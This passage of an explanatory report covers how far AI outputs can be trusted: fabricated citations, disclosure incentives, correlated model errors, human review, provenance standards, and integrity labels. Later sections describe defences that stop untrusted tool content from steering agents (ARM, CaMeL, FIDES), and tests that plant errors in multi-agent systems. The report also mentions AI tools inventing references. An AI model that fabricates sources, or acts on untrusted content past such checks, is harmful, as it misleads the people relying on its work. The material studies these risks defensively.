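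Writers often take references from earlier documents, trusting the earlier author to have read the source. An invented reference can spread this way and look better supported each time it is cited. In the Georgia case, the two fictitious cases passed from an attorney's filing into a court's order, where a reader had more reason to believe they were real.

One case can't show how often this happens. Counting the documents that contain the same invented reference wouldn't show this either, because two writers can get the reference separately from the same model. A researcher would have to establish that the later writer took it from the earlier document. The difference matters for prevention because correcting the first document could stop copying, but it wouldn't stop a model from repeatedly generating the same invented source.

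Invented references can be hard to spot because they may be partly real. The books wrongly attributed to Crawford combined a real author and publisher with titles close to those of her blog posts. Someone who searched quickly might have found her other work and been satisfied. Corrections also don't reach everyone. Deloitte's revised report appeared online six weeks after the journalist's enquiry, and anyone who had saved the first version would still have the invented books in their copy.

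### Admitting that AI was used

If readers trust an output too much because they think a person produced it, an obvious remedy is to tell them about the AI, and some clients now demand this. iAfrica reports that another Deloitte report, a 526-page study of healthcare for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, contained fake citations. The Canadian government has since changed its contract terms to require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI.

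In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann (2025, *The transparency dilemma*) found that people trusted someone less if that person admitted to using AI, and even less if a third party exposed their AI use. One person interviewed by Balayn and colleagues used a language model to polish emails to clients, and expected to look unprofessional if they blamed AI for a mistake.

These two penalties create an incentive to stay silent. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an author by *d* points, exposure lowers it by *x* points, and the chance of exposure is *q*. An author who cares only about their own reputation does better to stay silent if *q* × *x* is less than *d*. For example, if *d* is 10 and *x* is 30, silence is better for this author whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three.

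The chance of exposure depends on the kind of error. Anyone can look up a court case or a book and find that it doesn't exist, which is how outsiders uncovered the problems in Georgia, Australia and South Africa. Someone would have to read a sample of the letters to discover that 9.25% should have been 5%. The incentive to stay silent is therefore strongest when the error is hardest for readers to find.

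Readers may be right to trust disclosed AI work less. If such work contains more errors on average than other work, disclosure gives them useful evidence. They may also trust it too much to begin with, as participants often did in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Trusting it less would then bring their reliance closer to what the work deserves. On this view, the fall in trust shows that disclosure is working, and authors who lose trust by disclosing were previously trusted too much.

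The right size of the discount also depends on how likely it is that a report without a disclosure was written with AI. If 50 of 100 reports were written with AI and authors disclose it in only 10, then 40 of the 90 reports without a disclosure, or 44%, were also written with AI. If using AI justifies a discount of 10 points, those 90 reports deserve an average discount of 4.4. A reader who takes 10 points off the disclosed reports and nothing off the others judges the first group correctly but trusts the second too much. This penalizes authors who disclose by 10 points relative to the others, when only 5.6 would be justified.

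Less evidence exists on whether real readers discount AI-assisted work in proportion to its quality. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller among people who thought the technology was accurate, but it did not disappear. This suggests that beliefs about quality explain part of the penalty, though those beliefs may be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, trust in the adviser fell even though every final schedule was correct. That could still be reasonable, because an adviser who overlooks one invalid course may overlook another. A better test would give readers AI-assisted reports with different known error rates and measure whether they trusted the worse ones less.

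A disclosure can also point readers to the wrong part of a document. In the covering letter for its revised report to the employment department, Deloitte noted that it had added a record of the AI tool used in the technical analysis to the methodology sections. The department had agreed to that tool from the start. Deloitte listed no such addition for the tools that had completed the citations. A reader who saw only the new disclosure might have become more cautious about the analysis of the code, but the known errors were in the references and the court case summary.

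## When a check justifies renewed trust

By Deloitte's account, staff reviewed the references in its report but missed some of the errors. A reader who knew about that review would probably have trusted the references more, and would have been wrong to do so. A check justifies more trust in an output only if a bad output would have been less likely to pass it. In practice, that means:

- the check tests the property that the next use depends on
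- the check can fail, and somebody acts on the failure
- the checker tends to make mistakes on different outputs from the system that produced them

### Checks that test the wrong thing or can't fail

The analyst could confirm that the table of complaint letters has 2,000 rows, that no cells are blank, and that 185 divided by 2,000 is 9.25%. The table would pass all of these tests, but 9.25% would still be wrong as the share of letters that report injuries. It would be more useful for a clerk to reread the 185 flagged letters and find the 95 false alarms. That is all the company needs before it sends apologies to the flagged customers. But the clerk wouldn't find the ten missed injuries in the unflagged letters, so rereading only the flagged ones wouldn't be enough if the company has promised to investigate every injury.

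A check gives no reason for more trust if it is equally likely to pass right and wrong outputs. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are wrong, so the odds that an output is right are 19 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the chance that a right output passes, divided by the chance that a wrong one does. If every right output passes and only one wrong output in ten does, the odds rise to 190 to 1. Approval from a senior manager who approves everything leaves the odds at 19 to 1.

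### Shared blind spots

The quality of the accepted outputs depends heavily on how many errors the checker misses. The table assumes that a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and that the checker accepts all the correct ones.

| Share of errors the checker misses | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 15 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 30 | 3.1% |
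| 100% | 50 | 5.0% |

A checker might miss 60% of the errors because it shares the model's blind spots. If a customer writes that a hedge trimmer "nearly took my finger off", one language model may flag an injury by mistake, and a second model checking it may agree for the same reason. Planted errors wouldn't reveal this, so the company has to measure the miss rate on the first model's own mistakes.

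Mistaken rejections have less effect on the error rate among accepted outputs. If the checker misses 10% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct outputs, that error rate stays below 0.6%. But more than half of the rejected outputs would then be correct, and someone would have to look at them again.

A second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. If each misses 10% of errors independently, 1% get past both, but if the second misses everything the first one misses, 10% still get through.

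### How often language models make the same mistakes

One way to avoid shared blind spots is to have another company's model do the checking. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different the available models are. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, Stanford University's leaderboard.

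The comparison included only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

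Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, to people as well as models. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. But a tempting wrong answer can mislead a checker whatever makes it tempting, and the agreement was sometimes far too high for the questions to explain. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

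Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common. Accuracy mattered more on the Helm leaderboard, where the regression shows that coming from the same company adds about two percentage points to a pair's agreement on errors, while agreement rises by more than 13 points, to about 74%, if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Separate work by Goel and others, which Kim and colleagues cite, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern gives no reason to expect that replacing both the producer and the checker with stronger models would make their errors more independent.

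When one model marks another by comparing answers, it misses the mistakes they share. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions and the judge on 80. Both are wrong on 15, and they give the same wrong answer on nine of those. The judge accepts the 65 answers that both got right and the nine shared mistakes, so it reports 74% accuracy and misses nine of the model's 30 errors. If the two models made mistakes independently and chose at random among three wrong answers to each question, the judge would miss about two.

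Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation throughout the Helm data. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. The researchers recommend using known answers to calibrate the results for each pair of model and judge.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over to the complaint letters. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The company would need to know how often the second model is wrong on the letters the first got wrong.

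Using many models isn't a simple solution either. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, unrelated rankings would leave 0.3% of applicants without any interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Part of that is legitimate, since good rankings should agree about an unsuitable applicant, but an applicant turned down 20 times has still not had 20 independent assessments.

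A checker that uses different evidence is likely to be more independent than one that is just a different company's model. A second model that rereads the letter about the hedge trimmer works from the same ambiguous sentence, while a clerk who phones the customer gets new evidence. The outsiders who found the invented court cases and books also consulted another source of evidence rather than just judging whether the references looked right.

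### What happens when people review AI outputs

Human reviewers don't learn from the same training data as a language model, so their mistakes might differ from the model's. But a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may simply adopt it. One proposed remedy is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice.

Spillner and colleagues tested this in the experiment on students at risk of dropping out. One group of 146 people made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Another 152 saw the AI's prediction immediately. Predicting first raised the odds that people would accept the AI's wrong predictions by a factor of roughly 1.6. Explanations of the AI's predictions had no significant effect on this.

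Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the advice that followed. An earlier experiment they cite found the opposite, with less overreliance when people decided first. The new result rests on only four wrong predictions, so it may depend on how plausible those four were. It is still a good reason not to assume that having people decide first reduces overreliance.

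People who decided before seeing the AI's advice were right 67% of the time at first, and they changed their answer 35% of the time when the AI disagreed. Across both groups, the final decisions were right 73% of the time. The advice helped, but the reviewers did no better than the AI alone, which was also right 73% of the time.

The earlier advice to hide the model's flags from a clerk whose labels will correct the count still holds. Those labels are the clerk's first answers. The danger comes if the clerk then sees the flags and is allowed to revise the labels. The company could keep the first answers unchanged and send disagreements to another person who has seen neither the flags nor the clerk's labels.

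Showing reviewers how the AI reached its answer might also help, because they could then find the faulty step. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who judged ten factual claims using Wikipedia documents. The AI had split each claim into three smaller ones, and its final advice was right on seven of the ten. Everyone made a first decision before seeing the advice. The table gives the accuracy of their final decisions, and its first two columns are averages of the paper's results for each claim.

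| What reviewers did | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the AI's final advice | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Worked through the steps themselves, then saw the AI's | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Did the same and rated how useful each document was | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Reviewers who saw only the final advice did best overall. Those who also saw the AI's steps, without first working through them, accepted more of its mistakes. Those who worked through the steps first did not accept more mistakes, but they rejected more of the correct advice.

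He and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step procedure can help when the AI's advice is misleading. But on the averages above, it did no better than the final advice alone. It did help with one claim, about a species of moth, where the share of people who caught the AI's mistake rose from 9% to 26%. With another, about the renaming of a luxury train company, the share fell from 33% to 15%. There were only three wrong answers to catch, and the results vary too much between them to support a general rule.

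People who judged the smaller claims more accurately also judged the whole claims more accurately (70% against 58%). This might mean that checking the smaller claims carefully helps people judge the whole claim, or only that some people are better at fact-checking. Asking everyone to rate the documents was meant to encourage careful work, but it increased their mental load and lowered their accuracy.

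Even the best groups accepted about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes. This rate can't be assumed to hold for human review in general, because the researchers selected the claims and paid crowd workers to judge them, and the AI's answers came from older models, including GPT-3.5. A company that relies on human review should measure its own reviewers' miss rate. It can do this by mixing real model errors into their ordinary work, using cases where it knows the correct answer.

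### How many outputs to check

When people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 60 items and an error rate of 4.9%, that chance is 5%. Someone who finds no error in 60 random items can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 5%. If one of the 60 is wrong, the limit rises to nearly 8%. When no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 error-free items to show that the rate is below 1%.

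The confidence comes from how rarely the procedure would mislead. The model in the letters example is wrong 5.25% of the time. About 4% of the time, a clerk who read 60 random letters would find no mistakes and wrongly conclude that the error rate was below 5%.

This limit covers only errors that the checker can recognise. If the clerk misses 60% of the model's mistakes, finding none in 60 letters shows only that the rate of mistakes the clerk would notice is below 4.9%, so the true error rate could be as high as 12%.

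The limit also covers all kinds of errors together, while the next user may need a limit on one kind. A random sample of 60 letters contains about three that report an injury. If the model flagged all three, that result is consistent with missing 63% of injuries. To show that the model misses fewer than 5%, the clerk would need about 60 injury letters, which would mean reading roughly 1,200 randomly chosen letters.

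The sample has to be fresh as well. Suppose the clerk finds two mistakes, the company adjusts the model's instructions until those two letters come out right, and the clerk checks the same 60 letters again. They will now pass, but the company chose the new instructions partly because they work on these letters, so it needs 60 new ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

An output is worth checking when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause, outweighs the effort of checking. This assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 40% of errors, the expected benefit is only 40% as large.

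Suppose the company pays someone $2 to read a letter. An unflagged letter has a 0.55% chance of reporting an injury (10 in 1,815).

| Use of the unflagged letter | Loss from a missed injury | Expected loss per letter | Worth $2 to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to call back first | $100 | $0.55 | No |
| Promising to investigate every injury | $5,000 | $27.55 | Yes |

The analyst was right to leave the unflagged letters unread when arranging callbacks. That decision doesn't show that someone who later uses the same column to keep the promise can skip checking them. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but the loss is 50 times as large in the second.

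Reuse can also justify a check that no single user would pay for. Suppose reading 400 letters costs $800 and would save each of ten departments $150 by making the injury percentage more accurate. No department would pay $800 to save $150, but together they would save $1,500. If each considers only its own use, all ten will keep relying on an unchecked figure. The person who first publishes the figure is often best placed to arrange the check, but has to know that others will use the figure and for what purpose.

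### Proofs that a computer can check

With most checks, later users have to rely on whoever did the checking. A formal proof is an exception because any later user can easily repeat the check on exactly the same proof.

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, verifies that each step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and results already proved. The kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing it sounds. A reader can therefore check a proof by running the kernel again, without needing to know whether a professor or a language model wrote it or how many people have handled the file since.

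In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, a reader can be confident that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and the axioms. Otherwise, a mathematician still has to check the argument.

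The kernel can't verify that the formal statement means what the author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks like ordinary arithmetic but means something different. A mistake in a definition can be worse. If a theorem is about all objects with some property, and the definition of that property accidentally rules out every object, the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing.

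Mathematicians have to compare the formal statement and the definitions behind it with the claim in the manuscript. This usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof. They can also test a definition on familiar examples to see whether it gives the expected results. If the same model wrote the manuscript and translated its main claim into Lean, asking that model to compare the two would be a poor check, because one misunderstanding could affect both.

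There are smaller technical risks. The kernel could have a bug, and a proof can rely on an extra axiom that assumes what it was supposed to show. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so anyone who checks the list can easily find the second problem.

Few AI outputs allow a check this strong. A programmer could prove that a program adds up the injury flags correctly, but not that each flag is right, because there is no formal definition of an injury report.

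### Checks that institutions require

Courts and auditors have rules about what must happen before they rely on information that somebody else produced. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires that an expert's testimony help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule covers an expert's use of AI to reach a conclusion, but a party could present an AI system's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who only "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

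A proposed Rule 707 would extend the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the version released for public comment in August 2025 exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers.

The comments were mixed. Some people thought the phrase "machine-generated" would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage and location data. Others worried that parties with little money couldn't afford the technical experts. In May 2026, the committee responded with a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and allows other proof of reliability only in exceptional circumstances.

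The draft's explanatory note lists "function creep", the use of a system for purposes its makers didn't intend, among the problems that make AI evidence unreliable. Requiring a reliable application to the facts of the case addresses this directly, since a party couldn't rely only on a test on different material. The preference for an expert's explanation is harder to defend. Someone can explain how a model works without knowing how often it is wrong. The unbiased validation tests that some commenters suggested would measure that. However, an opponent can cross-examine the expert but not the AI system, and has a strong incentive to find mistakes. In the Georgia case, the wife's side found the invented citations that the trial court had missed.

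Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Furman reports that the committee decided in May not to recommend action and to study the draft further. Expert panellists at its October meeting had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were moving slowly towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

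Ontario's proposals have got further. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent revised rules to the attorney general for approval. They would require parties to disclose the AI system, how its developers trained it, and the prompts. This would help the other side check the evidence, though disclosure isn't itself a check. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued during the consultation that existing law could already deal with AI evidence.

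Under International Standard on Auditing 500, *Audit Evidence*, an auditor who uses information that a company produced must evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the auditor's purposes. This rule applies whether or not the company used AI. Where necessary, the auditor must get evidence that the information is accurate and complete, and evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough. The company's own satisfaction with its figures isn't sufficient, because the auditor is using them for a new purpose.

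Suppose an auditor wants to use the injury flags to judge whether the company has set aside enough money for compensation claims. Rereading flagged letters would test whether the flags are accurate, but the auditor also needs evidence that they are complete, because a missed injury could lead to an unexpected claim. A random sample of 60 unflagged letters would contain none of the ten missed injuries about 71% of the time. The auditor would do better to start from a separate record, such as insurance claims or hospital bills that customers have sent in, and check whether the model flagged the matching letters.

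## Records and labels that travel with an output

A check helps later users only if they know about it. The clerk who read 400 of the complaint letters knows that about 5% report an injury, but the committee has a report that gives 9.25% and doesn't mention the clerk's check. Provenance is the record of what went into an output, which system produced it, and what happened to it afterwards. If this record accompanied the figure, the committee could find the clerk's results.

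### What a useful record contains

For the 9.25%, the record could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | All 2,000 complaint letters from this year |
| System and version | Letter model, version 3 |
| Settings | Temperature zero, with the full prompt attached |
| Later changes | The colleague divided 185 flags by 2,000 letters |
| Checks | A clerk read 400 random letters without seeing the flags. The model had flagged 18 of the 20 that report an injury and 19 of the other 380 |
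| Uses the checks support | Choosing which letters to read, and counting injuries after a correction |
| Open questions | No rule yet on injured pets |

Most of these entries only identify the figure, but the row on checks contains the clerk's results, not just the word "checked", so the committee can use it to correct the figure. In the clerk's check, the model found 90% of the injury letters and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The formula for reusing error rates then gives a true share of (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5%. The 90% is rough because it comes from 20 letters, but even a hit rate of 80% would give 5.7%.

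*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short record for handoffs between agents that write software. The record names the output and the agent that produced it, lists the agent's claims about the output and the evidence for them, and has a field for unresolved matters. In the paper's example, an agent passes on a software design with a note that it has not checked the version of one component. Such a note may be more useful than several favourable entries because it shows the receiver what to check. But the agent fills in the record itself, so the field for unresolved matters can include only the doubts it has noticed.

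### One percentage in W3C PROV

Programs can exchange such records only if they share a vocabulary. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has one called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea, with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or software.

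The committee's percentage needs nine statements.

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging run | used | 2,000 letters |
| Flagging run | wasAssociatedWith | Letter model, version 3 |
| Letter model, version 3 | actedOnBehalfOf | Analyst |
| Column of flags | wasGeneratedBy | Flagging run |
| Calculation | used | Column of flags |
| Calculation | wasAssociatedWith | Colleague |
| 9.25% | wasGeneratedBy | Calculation |
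| 9.25% | wasDerivedFrom | Column of flags |
| 9.25% | wasAttributedTo | Colleague |

A committee member can trace the percentage back through these statements to the flags, the model and the letters. The record can include the prompt as a "plan", PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow.

The "wasDerivedFrom" statement adds information that the other statements don't imply. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while producing the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Similarly, the colleague might have opened last year's report just to copy its layout. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides when one thing derives from another.

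PROV also treats a changed thing as a new entity. A car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be separate entities, as can the flags before and after a clerk corrects them. This matters because a check of one version may not apply to the next.

All nine statements can be true even though 9.25% is far from the actual share of injury letters. PROV's core relations describe who did what with which things, so a company that wants to record error rates has to add its own attributes for them.

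### Verified origin and verified truth

A record is also only as good as the honesty and care of whoever writes it. Software and media companies have responded with digital signatures, which show who issued a record and whether anyone has altered it since.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for software packages. Its *Build* page sets out four levels for the process that turns source code into a finished package.

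| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the build worked | Mistakes, though the record is easy to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform that separates builds and protects the signing keys | Tampering during the build |

SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 in November with a second track, which covers how people write, review and manage the source code.

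A build level applies to one build and not to the components that went into it, so an L3 package can contain L0 components. SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* argues that if a package could reach a level only after all its components had, everyone would have to wait for the people at the start of the supply chain. Independent ratings let teams work in parallel and begin where the risk is greatest. But a user who sees "L3" on a package still has to look up the levels of its components.

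The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records for photos, videos and other media. C2PA (2025) bases the credentials on existing technology, including the X.509 certificates that also identify secure websites. In February, C2PA (2026) described version 2.3 as the latest and reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the credentials. C2PA says a credential for AI-generated media can include the prompt, reference images and settings. It can also mark AI use separately for each action, so viewers can distinguish a photograph later edited with AI from an image generated by AI.

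Both systems can verify where an output came from without showing that its content is true. A valid credential can show that a photo came from a particular news agency and that nobody has altered it, but the caption may still name the wrong city. An L3 build can faithfully package a program that adds up the wrong column. If the company signed its 9.25% figure, the signature would prove only that the company issued it.

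A verified origin is still useful because it shows which evidence applies. If readers know that version 3 of the model produced the flags, a test of version 3 is relevant and a test of version 4 may not be. If they don't know the version, they can't be sure that a test, however good, covered the same system.

### Separate grades for source and claim

Intelligence services have long graded a source and its claim separately. In the system common among NATO countries, often called the Admiralty code, an analyst gives each report a letter and a number. The letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if the analyst can't judge its reliability. The number rates the claim from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if the analyst can't judge its truth. A doubtful claim from a usually reliable source is graded B4.

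The committee might grade its figure B6, with a B because the colleague is usually reliable and a 6 because the members know nothing else about how common injuries are. A single grade, such as "fairly trustworthy", would hide this difference. The sales presentation and the trade magazine wouldn't change the 6 to a 1, because repeating the 9.25% doesn't confirm it.

The grades F and 6 are particularly useful for AI outputs because they distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence of unreliability, much as the uncertainty figure does in subjective logic. Someone who has to rate an unfamiliar model as either "reliable" or "unreliable" can only guess.

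The code also has two weaknesses. The letter grades the colleague's reports in general, but the committee needs to know how far to trust this model's injury counts. For AI outputs, it would be better to grade a particular system on a particular task. There is also no obvious rule for deciding whether a B3 deserves more trust than a C2.

### Code and the tools behind it

The relevant history of a piece of software includes the tools used to build it, such as compilers, which translate the source code people write into a form computers can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could add something to a program that appears nowhere in the program's source code. The compiler could also pass this ability on to new versions of itself, so even someone who read all the source code, including the compiler's, wouldn't find it. Anyone who runs a program therefore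 relies on a chain of tools they probably haven't examined.

V and colleagues argue that teams of AI agents recreate this problem on a larger scale. Suppose a developer approves one agent's design, and a second agent writes code to fit it. The developer may then read only the code, while still depending on the design. An assumption that was harmless while the agents were discussing the design may become hard to remove once code relies on it. The paper proposes a way to classify such cases but gives no data on how common they are.

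The comparison with Thompson holds only in part. His addition was invisible in the source code, whereas an agent's design and code are ordinary text that a developer can read and test. But the origin of an agent's code is harder to confirm. Under SLSA, someone can make the record later by rebuilding the package and getting the same result. An agent given the same task twice may write two different programs, so running it again often can't confirm where a program came from, and someone has to make the record while the agent is working.

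### The lowest label wins

Full records are too long for most readers and too complex for a program to act on. An integrity label is a machine-readable mark of how far users may trust a piece of data, and it follows the data through a program.

The idea goes back to a model Kenneth Biba published in 1977. Earlier computer security work had focused on secrecy, while Biba wanted to stop unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. In the strict version, a process can't read data below its own integrity level or write data above it. A more permissive version lets the process read anything, but lowers its level to that of the lowest-level data it has read. Labelling systems usually do the same, giving each result the lowest label among its inputs.

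This is straightforward in an ordinary program, because a programmer can see which inputs each calculation uses. But anything in a language model's context may influence anything the model writes, so once it has read one low-label document, all its later outputs should have the low label too.

Some agent systems are designed to limit this. CaMeL, as Chinaei (2026) describes it in *Causality Laundering*, takes the steps of a task only from the user's request, so documents the agent reads later can supply a name or a date but can't change the steps. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), tracks labels as the agent works and can hide selected information from the model that plans the next step. In tests it performed a wide range of tasks, with what the paper calls a modest loss in utility compared with systems that lack its security guarantees.

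Chinaei's system, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), sits between an agent and its tools and keeps a graph of which data went into which action. Its five trust levels, from lowest to highest, are tool descriptions, results from untrusted tools, results from trusted tools, the user's messages, and the operator's instructions. An action takes the lowest level of any data it depends on, however many steps back. By default, ARM blocks the action if that level is below "results from trusted tools". The whole check took less than a millisecond in sessions with tens of tool calls. Chinaei tested only three constructed cases, which can't show how often ARM would block useful work.

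These levels rank the authority of sources and don't account for the model's own mistakes. If the model misread a letter from a trusted archive, an action based on the misreading would keep the archive's level. A company that wants labels to reflect accuracy has to treat the model as another input with its own level.

### One unverified field

Suppose the clerk puts the 400 hand-read letters into a table with four columns: letter number, date, product and injury. The clerk verifies all but one of the 1,600 fields. The exception is an illegible product name, which a model guesses is "garden tools".

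If a table has a single label, a guess in the product column makes the whole table "unverified", along with everything calculated from it, including results that don't use that column. If each field has its own label, only the results that depend on the guess are affected.

| Result | Columns used | One label for the table | One label per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters per month | Date | Unverified | Verified |
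| Injury share of all letters | Injury | Unverified | Verified |
| Injury share by product | Product, injury | Unverified | Unverified |

ARM allows this kind of labelling. In a contact record, for example, the name can have a higher level than an email address that came from outside. But someone has to assign those levels. Chinaei points out that a field without its own level takes the level of the whole record, and if every field does this, field-level labels add nothing.

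Even the label in the last row of the table is stricter than necessary. Suppose the sample contains 200 letters about each product, 10 of which report injuries. If the model guessed the product wrong for one letter and that letter reports an injury, the shares change from 5% each to 4.5% for garden tools and 5.5% for kitchen appliances. If the letter reports no injury, the shares barely change. Yet the label would be the same if a model had guessed all 400 products. A note such as "1 of 400 products unverified" would let readers judge the effect.

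In large systems the rule can make labels useless. If each input independently has a 5% chance of being unverified, a result with 20 inputs has a 36% chance of staying verified, and a result with 100 inputs has a 0.6% chance. Almost every result ends up with the lowest label, so users have no reason to pay attention to it.

The rule can also be too generous, because the lowest label doesn't show how errors add up. A conclusion that needs five inputs, each right 95% of the time, would get the same label as those inputs, but it may be sound only 75% of the time, as in the earlier five-step example.

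### Who may raise a label

Under the lowest-label rule, processing alone can never raise a label, because copying, adding up or summarising unverified data produces no new evidence about it. A label should rise only through endorsement, which means raising an output's trust level after a check that is good enough for the purpose. If the clerk phones the customer and learns that the product was a kettle, the clerk can correct and endorse that field. The system can then recalculate the labels of everything that depends on it.

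Chinaei treats raising labels as an open problem. Whoever raises a label must be independent of the language model and hard to manipulate. Chinaei suggests granting permission only for specific values or transformations and recording each use.

The company's clerk could be allowed to endorse entries about products and injuries because the clerk has read the letters. The colleague has seen only the table, so could endorse the arithmetic but not the flags. The model shouldn't endorse its own flags, and a second model that makes many of the same mistakes would be little better. Each endorsement also has to identify the exact version it covers. The AI agent that found a passport application ready had endorsed a draft, and its endorsement should have lapsed when the applicant edited a required field.

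Endorsing a transformation is less familiar but useful, as the corrected injury count shows. The count combines 2,000 unverified flags with 400 hand-read letters, so the lowest-label rule would label it unverified. But the method corrects for bad flags, so a statistician could endorse the method itself. Any estimate made by correctly applying it to a random, carefully read sample could then have a higher label, with its margin of error attached. The individual flags would stay unverified.

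### Tracking claims between agents

Labels can also apply to single claims in a conversation. Xie and colleagues, who studied how planted errors spread among agents, built a software layer that tracks where each claim came from. It intercepts every message between agents, splits it into claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed.

- A claim that follows from confirmed claims is green and goes through.
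- A claim that contradicts them is red, and the sender gets it back with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- Any other claim is yellow, and its treatment depends on the mode.

The fastest mode forwards yellow claims with an uncertainty tag. The strict mode checks all of them against outside evidence. The balanced mode checks only those from agents with a central role, such as the one that combines the others' work. A yellow claim that passes becomes green, which amounts to an endorsement. A claim the layer hasn't confirmed may still travel with its tag, but later claims can't become green by agreeing with it.

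Each test run contained a planted error. The table compares the three modes with a simpler method, in which agents review their own messages before sending them.

| | Final result free of the error | Free of the error and usable | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review themselves | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
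| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper's main claim is that the layer kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the fastest mode's average across nine settings (three agent frameworks, each tested with three wordings of the error), and in one setting the rate was only 58%. The strict mode uses almost twice as many tokens as the balanced mode for a gain of one or two percentage points, so it is probably worth using only when an error would have very serious consequences.

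Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. The layer barely helped when it could screen claims but not block them. Only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without the layer, even though this version used 34,991 tokens per run.

The layer's value depends largely on whether the claims it confirms are true. It checked yellow claims with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a knowledge base the researchers built, and a company might not have a reference this good. A mistaken confirmation could do more harm than having no layer, because the layer would then pass every restatement of the false claim and send back messages that contradict the claim. The figures in the table count only the planted errors, so this harm wouldn't appear in them.

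### Finding everything built on a mistake

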